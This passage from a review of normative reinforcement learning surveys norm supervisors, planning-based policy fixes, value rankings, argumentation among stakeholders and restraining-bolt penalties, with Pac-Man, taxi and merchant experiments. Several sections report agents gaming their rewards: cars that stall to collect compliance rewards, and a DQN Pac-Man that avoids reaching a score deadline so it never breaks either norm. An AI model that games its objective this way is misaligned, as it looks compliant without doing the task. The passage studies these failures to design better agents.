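| Two ghosts | r = 5, k = 1 | 0.02 | 91% | 1,209 |
| Two ghosts | r = 5, k = 6 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,257 |
| Four ghosts | Learned policy alone | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| Four ghosts | r = 5, k = 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| Four ghosts | r = 5, k = 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

In the maze with two ghosts, the longer horizon did not visibly reduce the number of ghosts eaten, which was already very low. In the larger maze, it cut the number from about 90 to 30 in 1,000 games. Planning also raised the win rate in both mazes. The gain in the larger maze was ten percentage points, which is far too large to be chance. Pac-Man won more often than without any norm, perhaps because an agent that plans to keep clear of scared ghosts is less likely to be next to one when it recovers. Each plan took at most 54 milliseconds on average,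 so in Pac-Man the method is fast enough to use during play.

The final experiment used a router that stores copies of popular content in a cache with 18 places, with no grid or learned policy. When the cache is full, a simple standard rule discards the item that has gone unused for longest. Adam and Eiter added two norms, which forbid keeping news for more than 10 time steps and discarding government content less than 20 steps old. Across five simulations of 30 seconds each, three-step fixes reduced violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370 and of the government norm from 287 to 88. The cache answered 24 requests instead of 25. All 88 remaining violations occurred in one simulation, where requests for government content filled the cache and made violations unavoidable. Policy fixes evidently work with any policy that can rank its options, including those not learned through reinforcement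 learning.

### Using the plans as lessons

A policy fix corrects the agent's moves without changing what it has learned. The policy still produces routes that the norm forbids, so the solver has to run again each time. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) build the fixes into the policy itself, in their case a neural network. OFTEN stands for "on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms."

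*Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) describes the method as a form of reinforcement learning from demonstrations, in which the agent learns from examples of good behaviour as well as from its own trial and error. Here the examples are the solver's plans, which are used to fine-tune a network that can already play. Noothigattu and colleagues also used demonstrations, but their program had to infer the norm from recorded games. With a solver, the designer writes the norm down and the solver derives the examples from it.

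Neufeld and colleagues reproduce the Pac-Man results in their 2026 paper. Both methods in the table started from a deep network:

| Norms | Method | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Policy fixes | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Vegan | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Vegetarian | Policy fixes | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |
| Vegetarian | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |

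Under the vegan norm, training the agent on the plans removed about two thirds of the violations that remained when it only followed the plans. Under the vegetarian norm, the main benefit was that the agent played better. Training with the supervisor had a similar advantage over filtering. Training on the plans is slower because a solver has to produce them.

### The price of a model

The original supervisor needed no model of the environment beyond what its norms contained. Policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL both need a model, which someone has to write in ASP for each new environment. A good model can prevent mistakes that the supervisor made. For example, a plan could anticipate the collision at the power pellet, but only if the modeller knew the order in which the game updates its state.

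Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, tried planning with a deliberately incomplete model. The agent has to cross a frozen lake to a goal while avoiding holes, and another figure is also moving on the ice. The model left out the slipperiness of the ice and how the other figure would move. One norm forbade the agent to share a tile with that figure, and a contrary-to-duty obligation required it to move straight on if it did. Planning made learning faster, and the agents learned norms about fixed features of the lake, but they had much more trouble with norms about moving things and with contrary-to-duty obligations. A robot among people will also have an incomplete model, whereas an exact one is possible for a router or a board game.

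Both methods also handle only maintenance norms, which suit a short horizon. A robot that must not spill coffee violates the norm at a particular step, and a six-step plan can include that step. A robot that must deliver a parcel by noon violates nothing until noon. Until the deadline comes within the horizon, every plan has a penalty of zero, so the planner lets the policy delay the delivery, perhaps until the robot can no longer arrive on time.

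A planner that works out the whole route to a goal avoids this difficulty. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes one written in ASP for agents that do not learn. Its rules can have exceptions and priorities, much like those of defeasible deontic logic, and each violation adds one to three penalty points. When an emergency leaves no plan that complies with the rules, the agent chooses the plan with the fewest points. An earlier version of the framework chose the shortest plan instead.

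In Tummala and Inclezan's traffic example, a car can reach its destination by driving through a street marked "Do not enter," which adds 3 penalty points. Driving at 65 miles an hour where the limit is 45 adds another 3. The earlier version ranked the fast and slow trips equally, while the new one ranks the slow trip higher. But a third route, on which the car fails to stop for pedestrians, also gets 3 points if the traffic light is green, so the planner ranks it equal to the slow trip through the forbidden street. Tummala and Inclezan use this scale only as an illustration and later refine the penalty for pedestrians, but looking further ahead would not have corrected the original penalty.

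## Values, stakeholders and explanations

Tummala and Inclezan's penalty points rank violations, but they don't record why one violation is worse than another. One possible reason is that norms serve different values. A duty to take shelter in a storm serves safety, while a taxi's duty to take passengers to their destination serves the value of doing one's job. Ranking the values also ranks the norms, and a person who questions a decision can get an answer in familiar terms. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) built a supervisor that compares values when violation counts are tied and can explain the result.

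### Violations first, then values

The normative narrator uses deolingo, an answer set solver extended with obligations and prohibitions. Like the supervisor when it tests each action separately, the narrator works out which norms each action would break. It keeps the actions with the fewest violations:

$$A_N(s) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{a \in A(s)} \Big( \#\{p : O(p) \text{ holds and } p \text{ does not}\} + \#\{p : F(p) \text{ and } p \text{ both hold}\} \Big)$$

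Here F(p) means that p is forbidden. If some actions break no norm, only those remain. The original supervisor needed a separate lesser-evil score for deadlocks, where every action breaks a norm, but this count covers both cases. When several actions tie and each breaks at least one norm, a second program compares the values that the broken norms serve.

Neufeld and van Berkel tested the narrator on a standard practice task in which a taxi drives a passenger through a maze. They added a shelter, a home that may be at risk of flooding, and rain that can develop into a hurricane. A hurricane counts as an emergency. Being at the shelter counts as being safe, and so does being at home if there is no flood risk.

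Suppose a hurricane has struck and the taxi has a passenger. The shelter is to the west and the passenger's hotel is to the east.

| Duty | Value it serves | Going west | Going east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place in an emergency | Safety | Broken | Broken |
| Head for a safe place if not yet there | Safety | Kept | Broken |
| Be at the destination with a passenger on board | Duty | Broken | Broken |
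| Head for the destination if not yet there | Duty | Broken | Kept |

The second and fourth duties are contrary-to-duty obligations, which are necessary because a taxi that has just picked someone up cannot already be at the destination. Going west, going east and going north each break three norms, and going north also brings the taxi closer to the hotel. Since Safety ranks above Duty, the narrator leaves west as the only option.

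The ranking of values matters only when actions break the same number of norms, so minor norms can still outweigh a serious one, as they did in the pedestrian case. Suppose someone added a norm that the taxi must follow the passenger's directions, and the passenger asked to go east. Going west would then break four norms and going east three, so the taxi would drive east through the hurricane towards the hotel.

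A designer can also prioritize safety by writing an exception. The full norm base contains a strong permission not to be at the destination in an emergency, which cancels both duties to the passenger. Going west then breaks one norm and going east breaks two, so there is no tie. Neufeld and van Berkel left the permission out of the case above to have a conflict to explain.

### Fewer passengers delivered

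They also measured how an agent trained for two million steps behaved over 100 episodes with and without the narrator. The violation counts are averages per episode.

| Measure | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place in an emergency | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for a safe place | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination with a passenger | 2.66 | 6.24 |
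| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The taxi always headed for safety when it had to, but it delivered little more than half of its passengers. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that it sometimes waited at a safe place so long that the episode ended before it could pick up or drop off the passenger.

The two duties to *be* somewhere are poor measures of the taxi's conduct, because the taxi breaks them at every step of even the most direct journey. The paper does not explain why violations of the duty to be at the destination more than doubled. One likely reason is that a taxi without the narrator drives on through the hurricane, when the permission excuses it from being at the destination. But a taxi that waits for the storm to pass finishes the journey in ordinary weather, when each step counts as a violation.

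### Why west and not east?

A passenger who asked for the hotel may want to know why the taxi is going the other way. The narrator provides a two-part contrastive explanation, which gives the reasons for choosing one action over another.

The first part, the illative tier, gives the case for each action. For going west, it lists the observed facts (the taxi would be heading towards safety), the facts that follow from constitutive norms (there is an emergency), the obligations in force, and the number of violations (three).

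The second part, the dialective tier, explains why the case for the other action was not strong enough. It begins with a trace, a record of which rules applied and in what order, produced by a program called xclingo. According to the trace, there is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency, so the taxi must be at a safe place. It isn't, so it must head for one, which it does by going west. A second chain of rules gives the taxi a duty to head for the hotel, which going west does not fulfil. The explanation ends by comparing values. Going east or north promotes Duty but opposes Safety, going west does the reverse, and Safety ranks higher.

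The sentences in the trace are notes that a person has attached to the rules, such as "Agent must be at a safe place because of emergency." These notes make the trace readable, but if someone changes a rule and forgets to change its note, the passenger will get a reason that no longer applies. Neufeld and van Berkel illustrate the explanations with a single scenario and report no test of whether passengers understand them.

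The explanation also covers only one moment. If the trained merchant stepped into a dangerous area it could have avoided, the trace would include that violation but not the two later violations that the step prevented. Neufeld and van Berkel plan to add explanations that compare the expected violations over time.

### Arguments from several parties

The taxi has one norm base and one ranking of values. In practice, an owner, a manufacturer and a government may all want a say in what a machine does. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes that the machine use argumentation to settle conflicts between their norms.

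In their example, a smart home that monitors the air detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The norms and observations yield five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Bad behaviour is for the parents to deal with, so don't alert the police |
| B | Law | A minor smoking marijuana is illegal, so alert the police |
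| C | Manufacturer | Protect customers' privacy, so don't alert the police |
| D | Teenager | Smoking for medical purposes is not illegal |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational |

One argument attacks another if accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. Here A and C each attack B, and B attacks both of them. D also attacks B, and E attacks D. The program looks for acceptable sets of arguments, in which no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D is rejected. B can't be accepted together with A or C, but each side can counterattack the other. Two acceptable sets therefore can't be extended any further, {B, E}, which alerts the police, and {A, C, E}, which doesn't.

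Liao and colleagues choose between the sets by the values that their arguments serve. They rank the values in the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good treatment of consumers and health. The first set serves legality and health, and the second serves all the values except legality. There is more than one way to compare sets of values, and they consider two:

- Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything else, so the home alerts the police.
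- Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that none of its own values rank below. Both sets contain health, which ranks lowest, so they tie.

So even if all the parties accept the ranking of values, a technical choice that few of them would notice can affect whether the home calls the police.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranking of values with a four-stage procedure. Jiminy first evaluates each party's arguments separately. If the resulting obligations conflict, it puts all the arguments into one graph. If the conflict remains, it pools the norms, so that an argument can combine norms from different parties. If there is still a conflict, it uses its own rules to decide which party takes precedence in the circumstances.

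In one example, a smart speaker has picked up signs of a threat to many lives. The user's norms require the speaker to protect privacy and to report such threats. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when it detects a threat. Pooling the norms creates a new argument. The manufacturer is registered in Norway, which counts as doing business there under the manufacturer's own norm, and a legal norm requires businesses there to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. This makes the conflict worse, with three incompatible sets of obligations instead of two. Jiminy's own rules then put the law above the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and above the user because there is a danger to society. The speaker must therefore obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

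### A judge for each norm

Alcaraz adapted Jiminy to train a reinforcement learning agent. His system builds a graph for each norm, containing arguments about whether the norm applies in the agent's current state. Each party has an "avatar", a set of rules that turns facts about the state into arguments.

One example is the norm against stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that the norm doesn't apply because the vehicle is a taxi. The law enforcement avatar attacks this exception if a parking space is nearby or the road is high-speed, and the company's own avatar attacks it if the taxi is out of service. Suppose a taxi in service has stopped on a city street beside an almost empty car park. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the judge accepts it and rejects the exception for taxis. No accepted argument then attacks the norm, so it applies and the agent receives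 −1 for the violation. Without the car park, the judge would accept the exception and stopping would be allowed.

When two arguments attack each other and leave the norm's status undecided, the judge uses a fixed order of the parties to resolve the conflict. If the norm is still undecided, the judge reports no violation, so an unresolved conflict has the same effect as a permission, as in the original supervisor.

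Alcaraz objects that the original Jiminy has to build and evaluate arguments while the machine is operating, and that it can't learn from the consequences of actions because it judges them in advance. It also makes each party's norms visible to the others. Liao and colleagues count that as an advantage, since it opens the norms to scrutiny, but Alcaraz thinks it gives a manufacturer with trade secrets a reason to disclose as little as possible. He therefore removes the avatars after training. If the agent later causes harm, an investigator can reconnect the avatars to find out which norms applied at the time. This can establish that the agent broke a norm, but not why, since the agent chose the action by its learned Q-values.

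### Learning a ranking from corrections

In the systems described so far, someone writes the norms and the ranking in advance. The filter in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) starts with no norms and gains them as people correct the agent. It uses the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons, in which a reason is a default rule from a fact to something the agent ought to do.

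The agent in their example has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water, and people in the water drown unless the agent pulls them out. Two default rules cover these situations:

$$\delta_1:\ \mathit{onBridge} \rightarrow \mathit{wait} \qquad\qquad \delta_2:\ \mathit{drowning} \rightarrow \mathit{rescue}$$

In Horty's theory, a rule is binding relative to a chosen set of rules if its premise holds, its conclusion doesn't contradict what follows from the set and the known facts, and no higher-ranked rule whose premise holds opposes it. A set is acceptable if it consists of exactly the rules that are binding relative to it.

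Suppose one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent can't both wait and go to the rescue. If δ₂ ranks above δ₁, the only acceptable set is {δ₂}, and the filter leaves only moves that begin a rescue. If the rules have no ranking, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both acceptable and the agent picks one at random. If it picks {δ₁}, the filter removes the step onto the bridge, and the agent waits while the person drowns.

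A "moral judge", possibly a human observer, then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent adds this rule if it didn't already have it and ranks it above the rule it acted on, so the next time it goes to the rescue. Baum and colleagues point out that people naturally criticise one another in this form, whereas few could write a norm base in deontic logic.

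The method depends on the judge being consistent, and inconsistent feedback is left to future work. Suppose a second observer sees the agent push someone off the bridge during a rescue and says it should have waited. If the agent follows the algorithm as printed, it adds the opposite ranking and keeps the first. Each rule now defeats the other, so the only acceptable set is the empty one. The filter then removes no actions, and the agent has no moral obligation in the situation both observers gave feedback on.

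*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents the first working version. A filter can stop the agent from pushing someone but can't teach it to carry out a rescue, so the design allows a separately trained network to handle rescues. In initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and behaved accordingly. A program with fixed rules acted as the judge, so the tests did not show how the agent would cope with people who disagree.

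### What a trace leaves open

Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it. A logical trace can establish only internal justification. It can prove that the taxi's norms and facts led to going west, but the proof would still be valid if the norms or facts were wrong.

The norm base treats a missing flood warning as no risk, just as it does the undetected cyclist at the red light. If the taxi heads for the passenger's home on that basis, the trace contains no error in reasoning, even if the street is under water. A passenger who knows about the flood can still point to the faulty step.

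Errors in the ranking or the definitions are harder to find. The smart speaker's recommendation is strange because it enforces a data protection law but rejects the duty to protect the user's privacy. The explanation is that the argument for obeying the law defeated the argument for privacy. It could do so only because Liao and colleagues had declared obeying the law and protecting privacy incompatible. That declaration is an input to the graph, so no argument in the graph defends it.

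The narrator has a similar problem. In the sample rule that Neufeld and van Berkel print, an action opposes Safety if it breaks the duty to *be* at a safe place. Taken literally, the rule means that going west also opposes Safety, since the taxi is still on the road. Their explanation makes sense only if the rule concerns the duty to *head* for a safe place. A passenger who read only that going east "opposes the value Safety" could not notice the difference.

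A trace also explains only the filter's part of a decision. In the hurricane example, the filter left a single action, so the trace explains the whole choice. When several actions remain, the learned policy picks one, and the trace doesn't show why.

### Who sets the ranking?

The systems differ in who decides which norm takes precedence. In the simplest case, the norms protect a single person. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025), a woman named Karli tells an AI system that it may share her medical records but must not tell her husband about her prescriptions. The system answers her daughter's questions and refuses to answer her husband's. No one has to rank the two statements, because a narrower prohibition overrides a broader permission. A later permission can also make an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition. Sharing anything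 that Karli hasn't permitted is forbidden by default. Olson and colleagues leave weighing the wishes of several people to future work.

| System | Who sets the ranking | What someone who rejects it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Normative narrator | Whoever supplies the norms and values | Ask for an explanation, but not change the result |
| Smart home (2018) | A certification authority, or the user if the system is not critical | Not specified |
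| Jiminy advisor (2023) | Not specified; the rules are given in advance | Revise their own norms, or switch Jiminy off if the device has a switch |
| Alcaraz's judge | Fixed in advance as an order of the parties | Ask an operator to override a norm, unless it is protected |
| Reason-based filter | The moral judge, one case at a time | Correct the agent, if they can act as its judge |
| Olson and colleagues | The person whose wishes are at stake | State a new norm |

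None of these systems has a procedure for settling a dispute about the ranking itself. In 2018 Liao and colleagues suggested that a further layer of argument might be needed to decide which values matter most. They also worried about fairness, since a party that submits its norms after seeing everyone else's could write them to its own advantage. The 2023 version includes one safeguard, which prevents a party from using its own disputed view of the facts to trigger a rule that ranks that party above the others.

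Jiminy's own rules can also fail to resolve a conflict. Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy could then let the agent choose any action, or enforce the obligations from a largest possible group of sets that don't conflict, but they don't choose between these options. The off switch has a similar effect to the first option, because a user who objects to one ranking can remove it only by removing every constraint, including those that the law and the other parties added to protect someone else.

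## Scaling to deep networks, images and traffic

Most of the systems described so far worked in mazes or on small maps, where the software supplied exact facts and a researcher wrote a few norms by hand. Using them in traffic would add five problems, and solving one would not solve the others.

| What has to scale | In the first Pac-Man tests | In traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning time | About a millisecond for an ordinary move | Several decisions a second, with many more objects |
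| Number of states | 220 cells and two ghosts | Too many to list |
| Number of norms | A handful | A whole traffic code, with exceptions |
| Labels | Exact coordinates from the game | Judgements from sensors, such as whether the way is clear |
| Writing the norms | A few researchers | Lawyers and programmers, who have to settle what vague terms mean |

Reasoning time is the easiest problem to deal with, because a designer can do the logical reasoning before or during training. The theorem prover then does not need to run while the agent acts.

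### Norms as penalties

A normative restraining bolt, the main alternative to run-time filtering, is a set of formally specified violation conditions, each tied to a penalty that the agent receives in training. The term "restraining bolt" comes from a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed it in 2019 for a method that rewards an agent when its behaviour satisfies a formula of temporal logic. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues reversed the method so that the formula describes a violation and the agent is penalised for satisfying it. They compare this to the approach of the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who held in 1958 that failing to meet an obligation necessarily brings a sanction.

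If p is obligatory when q holds, the violation condition is F(q ∧ ¬p), "at some point q holds and p does not". A duty with a deadline takes a slightly longer formula. Suppose the merchant, starting from home, must reach the market before sundown. The violation condition is

$$F\,\big(\mathit{home} \wedge (\neg\mathit{market}\ U\ \mathit{sundown})\big)$$

A program turns the formula into an automaton with three states. The automaton starts in a state where no duty is pending and moves to a second state when the merchant is at home. If the merchant reaches the market, it goes back to the first state. If the sun goes down first, it enters its final state and the merchant loses points.

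The agent's state includes the automaton's current state. Otherwise the agent could not tell in the evening whether it had already been to the market, and it is penalized only if it has not. With this addition, ordinary Q-learning works. In the test, a penalty of 50 made the merchant take a shorter, less profitable route and arrive before sunset. The original supervisor and policy fixes are poorly suited to duties of this kind.

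An automaton's moves fit in a small table, so training needs no theorem prover. But the automata increase the number of states, and three norms with three-state automata can make a table of Q-values 27 times as large.

An automaton that checks whether a violation has happened "at some point" would stay in its final state for ever after the first one. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset it after each violation, so that the pacifist merchant loses points for every dangerous area it enters. The formulas can refer to actions as well as states, which avoids the earlier problem with the ban on felling trees.

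A permission becomes a reward that cancels a penalty. The environmentally friendly merchant loses 100 points for taking wood and gets 100 back if it was carrying none. This works for a single exception, but rewards add up. If a designer wrote two permissions that both covered the same tree, the merchant would lose 100 points and get back 200, a net gain for using its permissions. The designer would have to write the second condition so that it never overlaps with the first. In defeasible deontic logic, two defeaters against the same ban have the same effect as one.

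### Why rewarding compliance leads to stalling

The original restraining bolt rewards compliance, which is a problem for conditional norms. A rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing is logically satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the inventors, points out that a car could therefore collect rewards for doing nothing and learn to delay reaching its destination.

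Neufeld and colleagues used a small example to prove that sometimes no reward is the right size. A merchant is in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It gets 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells. It is forbidden to take wood, and it receives a reward r for each step at which it has not broken this rule. It can also stay where it is and try 15 times, without success, to escape from bandits, after which the episode ends and it loses 50 points.

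| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Take only ore | $50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9)$ |
| Take ore and wood | $50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^9) - r\gamma^4$ |
| Stay and fail to escape | $r(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{14}) - 50\gamma^{15}$ |

For the first plan to beat the second, r has to make up for the value of the wood. For the first plan to beat the third, r has to be small enough that five extra steps of reward are not worth more than the journey. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the two conditions are

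$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103.1 \qquad\qquad r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4)} \approx 60.0$$

No number works, because below 103.1 the merchant steals wood, and above 60 it prefers staying with the bandits to making the lawful trip. Changing γ might help, but a designer may already have tuned it for the main task.

If the merchant instead loses r points when it takes wood and gets nothing for complying, the first condition stays the same and the second disappears. Staying with the bandits now earns nothing and ends with a loss of 50 points, so any penalty above 103.1 makes the merchant take the lawful trip.

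### Computing penalties from a ranking

In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error. This is awkward when norms conflict, because a designer usually knows which norm matters more but not how large the penalty for breaking it should be. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaced the hand-picked penalties with a ranking and an algorithm. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), an agent learns separate Q-values for each goal. Here each norm is a goal, and so is the original task.

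The ranking is strict, so the algorithm applies lexicographic selection to the norms in order. It computes the penalties in two stages:

1. It finds the convex hull, which is the set of policies that would be best under at least one choice of penalties.
2. It selects the policy that follows the ranking and solves a linear program for the smallest penalties under which that policy wins.

With V⃗ for a policy's expected totals on all the goals and w⃗ for the penalties (plus a weight of 1 for the task), the linear program is

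$$\text{minimise } r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad \text{so that} \quad \vec{w} \cdot \vec{V}^{\pi^*}(s) \ \geq\ \vec{w} \cdot \vec{V}^{\pi}(s) + \epsilon \ \text{ for every other policy } \pi \text{ in the hull}$$

where π* is the selected policy and ε a small positive margin. Neufeld and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal under these penalties follows the ranking.

In the main test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. With only the norm against danger, it circled near its home until the episode timed out. With both norms, it passed through the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, and went around the second even though that route had fewer resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because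 selling goods already gives the merchant a reason to reach the market, whereas avoiding danger means collecting fewer resources. So one can't infer the norms' ranking from the penalties, and the same penalties may be wrong for a map with a richer forest behind the bandits.

The algorithm doesn't scale. The hull can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state, which is about 95 trillion for 5 actions and 20 states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. For the merchant's two conflicting norms, the computation took about two and a half hours on a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory, while two easier norm sets needed only a computer with 16 gigabytes. The computation runs only once, before training, but a method that needs this much time and memory for two norms on a toy map is far from handling a traffic code.

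Separate Q-values make norms easier to change. An operator can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, which may require solving the linear program again but not recomputing the hull. In a test, the permission to take some wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. As with Alcaraz's taxi, norms can be changed this way only if they were included in training.

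### Neural networks in a narrow maze

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues dropped the algorithm and the table of Q-values, and instead trained neural networks with two standard methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes a description of the state and estimates a Q-value for every action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to choose actions directly and limits how much each update can change its choices.

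The maze is new too. It measures 5 by 18 cells and holds 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The highest possible score is 1,795 points, or 995 without eating ghosts. The networks receive one of two descriptions of the state:

- 83 features, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food.
- Two consecutive images of the game, in greyscale and at a third of their original height and width.

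Both versions also receive the current state of each norm's automaton. Each extra norm therefore adds a few inputs to a network but multiplies the number of rows in a table.

Four norms make up six norm bases:

| Norm | Content |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Do not eat ghosts |
| Permission | Eating the blue ghost is allowed |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| Penalty | After eating a ghost, stop for one move |

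Together, the vegan norm and the permission make Pac-Man vegetarian, though here he may eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The hungry norm directly conflicts with the vegan norm and takes priority over it. Ideally, a hungry vegan Pac-Man eats only one ghost, early in the game.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld and colleagues also gave up strict rankings because such rankings can keep an agent from moving, a problem unrelated to computing power. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car risks a collision whenever it leaves the garage and has no risk inside it. Under a strict ranking, no journey is important enough to justify that risk, so the car stays parked. Pac-Man had already shown this behavior in the full-sized maze, where he never left his starting position under lexicographic selection.

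The replacement is a score for finished policies, written ζ:

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{points}}{\text{maximum points}}\right] + \sum_{i=1}^{N} b^{\,w(i)}\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathit{max}_i - \mathit{viol}_i}{\mathit{max}_i}\right]$$

Here viol_i is the number of times the agent breaks norm i in a game, max_i is the most times it could do so, and w(i) is the norm's rank, which other norms may share. A very large b makes the ranking effectively strict, while a b close to 1 makes all the norms and the points count about equally.

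In an invented example, policy A breaks the higher norm on 5% of the possible occasions and the lower one on 10%, while policy B breaks the higher norm on 4% and the lower one on 60%. With b = 10, the norms contribute 100 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.90 = 104 to A's score and 100 × 0.96 + 10 × 0.40 = 100 to B's, so A is preferred. With b = 100, B is preferred, as it would be under a strict ranking of the norms. Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern in the hungry vegetarian's results, where the agent broke the higher norm only slightly less often as b rose and the lower one much more often. They set b to 10, but choosing its value remains a matter of judgement.

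The search program uses ζ only to compare sets of penalties, and the agent never trains on it. The program proposes penalties between 50 and 5,000, trains five agents with them, plays 1,000 games with each agent and computes ζ. It does this 100 times for each norm base and keeps the best set. For the vegan norm, it chose a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. On the merchant's map, it found different penalties from those of the exact algorithm, but they led to the same behaviour.

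The search mainly requires processor time, while the exact algorithm mainly requires memory. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a full search with runs of that length takes around 2,500 core-hours. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger norm bases to need only modestly more trials, but they have not tested this on more than three norms at once.

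### Results for each norm base

For the final results, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents per setting on the 83 features and had each play 10,000 games. The third column is the share of games in which Pac-Man broke the duty to eat a ghost in time, and the fourth is the number of forbidden ghosts eaten per game.

| Norms | Method | Duty to eat broken | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
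|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
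| Hungry vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 5% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The first two rows, in which all ghosts count as forbidden for comparison, show that the networks could play the game. This matters because Schiehl's networks had performed worse in a more complex maze than in a simple one. The vegan results are the clearest success. Agents that would otherwise eat nearly all four available ghosts ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games, and they won more often.

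Under the vegetarian norms, PPO committed fewer violations than DQN, partly because it ate fewer ghosts of both colours. It ate the blue ghost, which was allowed, 0.73 times per game, while DQN ate it 1.90 times. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the features to tell the ghosts apart. An agent doesn't break a norm by leaving a permission unused, so the violation count alone would make PPO look better at following the vegetarian norms.

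PPO handled the direct conflict almost as intended. Its hungry vegan agent ate about one ghost per game, ate more than one in 5.6% of games, and broke the duty to eat in 4%. With the contrary-to-duty obligation added, the PPO agent nearly always stopped for a move after eating a ghost, and the DQN agent always did.

DQN failed badly as a hungry vegan, and its figures suggest that it was stalling again. It broke the duty to eat in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining half, Pac-Man did neither, which is possible only if the game ended before he had 100 points. The deadline is a score, so an agent that never reaches it can't break the duty. The method was designed to prevent stalling by penalising violations, which removes the reward for delay. But this can't help when the agent controls the deadline and prefers to avoid both ways of meeting it. A deadline measured in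 time, such as sundown, would not have this loophole.

The penalties are partly to blame, because the search chose them for PPO and Neufeld and colleagues then reused them for DQN. Even penalties chosen for the right method may not be the best available. For the hungry vegetarian, an alternative set cut DQN's violations of the duty to eat from 17% to 8% of games, and the number of forbidden ghosts it ate from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. Compliance with both norms improved, so the difference is not due to how strict the ranking is. With five agents per trial, the search can apparently pick a set of penalties partly by luck.

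### Learning from images

With images, Neufeld and colleagues report results for DQN on three norm bases:

| Norms | Duty to eat broken | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 3.65 | 84% | 1,497 |
| Vegan | – | 0.0009 | 88% | 837 |
| Vegetarian | – | 0.10 | 90% | 1,176 |
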